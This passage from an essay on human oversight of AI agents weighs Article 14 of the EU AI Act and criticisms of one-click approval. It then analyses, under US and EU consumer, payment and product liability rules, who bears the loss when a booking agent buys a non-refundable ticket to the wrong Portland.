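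Defenders of Article 14 can point out that the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and achieve appropriate accuracy, so adding an approval button to an unreliable system doesn't make it lawful. This answers Green's objection in the text of the law, but a regulator can confirm that a button exists far more easily than it can find out whether people think before they press it.

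Sterz and colleagues' conditions suggest another reply, that oversight fails when people lack knowledge, power or time, and a better-designed job could provide these. A recruiter with an hour for each contested application may catch errors that a recruiter with ten seconds would miss. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with this, since it would allow good oversight and block the rest.

His argument also concerns officials who check decisions about other people. A user who approves her own agent's actions is also deciding what happens to her own files and money, and she is entitled to make that decision even if she is bad at spotting errors.

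### The wrong ticket

Suppose the employee, who lives in Chicago, wants to spend a weekend with her sister in Maine. She tells her agent about the visit and asks it to book a flight to Portland. The agent finds a non-refundable $380 ticket to PDX, the airport in Portland, Oregon, and the prompt reads "Book flight to Portland (PDX), 12 June, $380?" She approves it with one click and pays by debit card.

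Her approval is poor consent to a trip to Oregon, because the agent knew where her sister lives and could easily have named the state in the prompt. But the airline sold exactly the ticket the agent ordered and had no reason to suspect a mistake.

| Rule | What matters | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| UETA and contract law | Whether she can escape the purchase | The contract stands, unless the airline's system gave her no chance to correct an error that counts as hers |
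| Regulation E | Whether the payment was unauthorised | No refund, because she approved it |
| Anthropic's American consumer terms | Who answers for the agent's actions | She does, and any claim against the company is capped |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Whether the loss is of a kind it covers | No compensation, because the loss is purely financial |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Whether the agent is high-risk | It doesn't apply to an ordinary booking agent |

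An ordinary consumer rule may help her more than any of these. The US Department of Transportation requires airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to allow cancellation within 24 hours without penalty, if the customer books directly with the airline at least a week before departure. If she notices the mistake that evening, she can probably get a full refund, whoever was at fault.

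In the EU, the usual 14-day right to cancel an online purchase doesn't cover flights. But sellers must let consumers identify and correct input errors before they order, and a consumer isn't bound if the order button doesn't make clear that she will have to pay. Both rules assume the consumer sees the seller's page. When her agent reads the page and presses the button for her, it is unclear whether the seller has met these duties.

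In Europe, she would also have a better claim against the agent's provider. Anthropic's European terms preserve her statutory rights, and the liability cap may not apply to them. She could rely on those rights if an agent that confuses Maine with Oregon after being told about Maine isn't fit for purpose. She would still have to show that the failure was a fault in the service and that national law allows damages for the fare.

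If the prompt had read "Portland, Maine" and the agent had bought the Oregon ticket anyway, she would have read and approved an accurate request, and nobody could reasonably call the mistake hers. The airline could still argue that she is responsible for the tool she used, and the bank that she gave the agent access to her account. Her claim against the provider would be much stronger, but if she paid $20 a month under the American terms, a court that enforced the cap would award her at most $120 of the $380.
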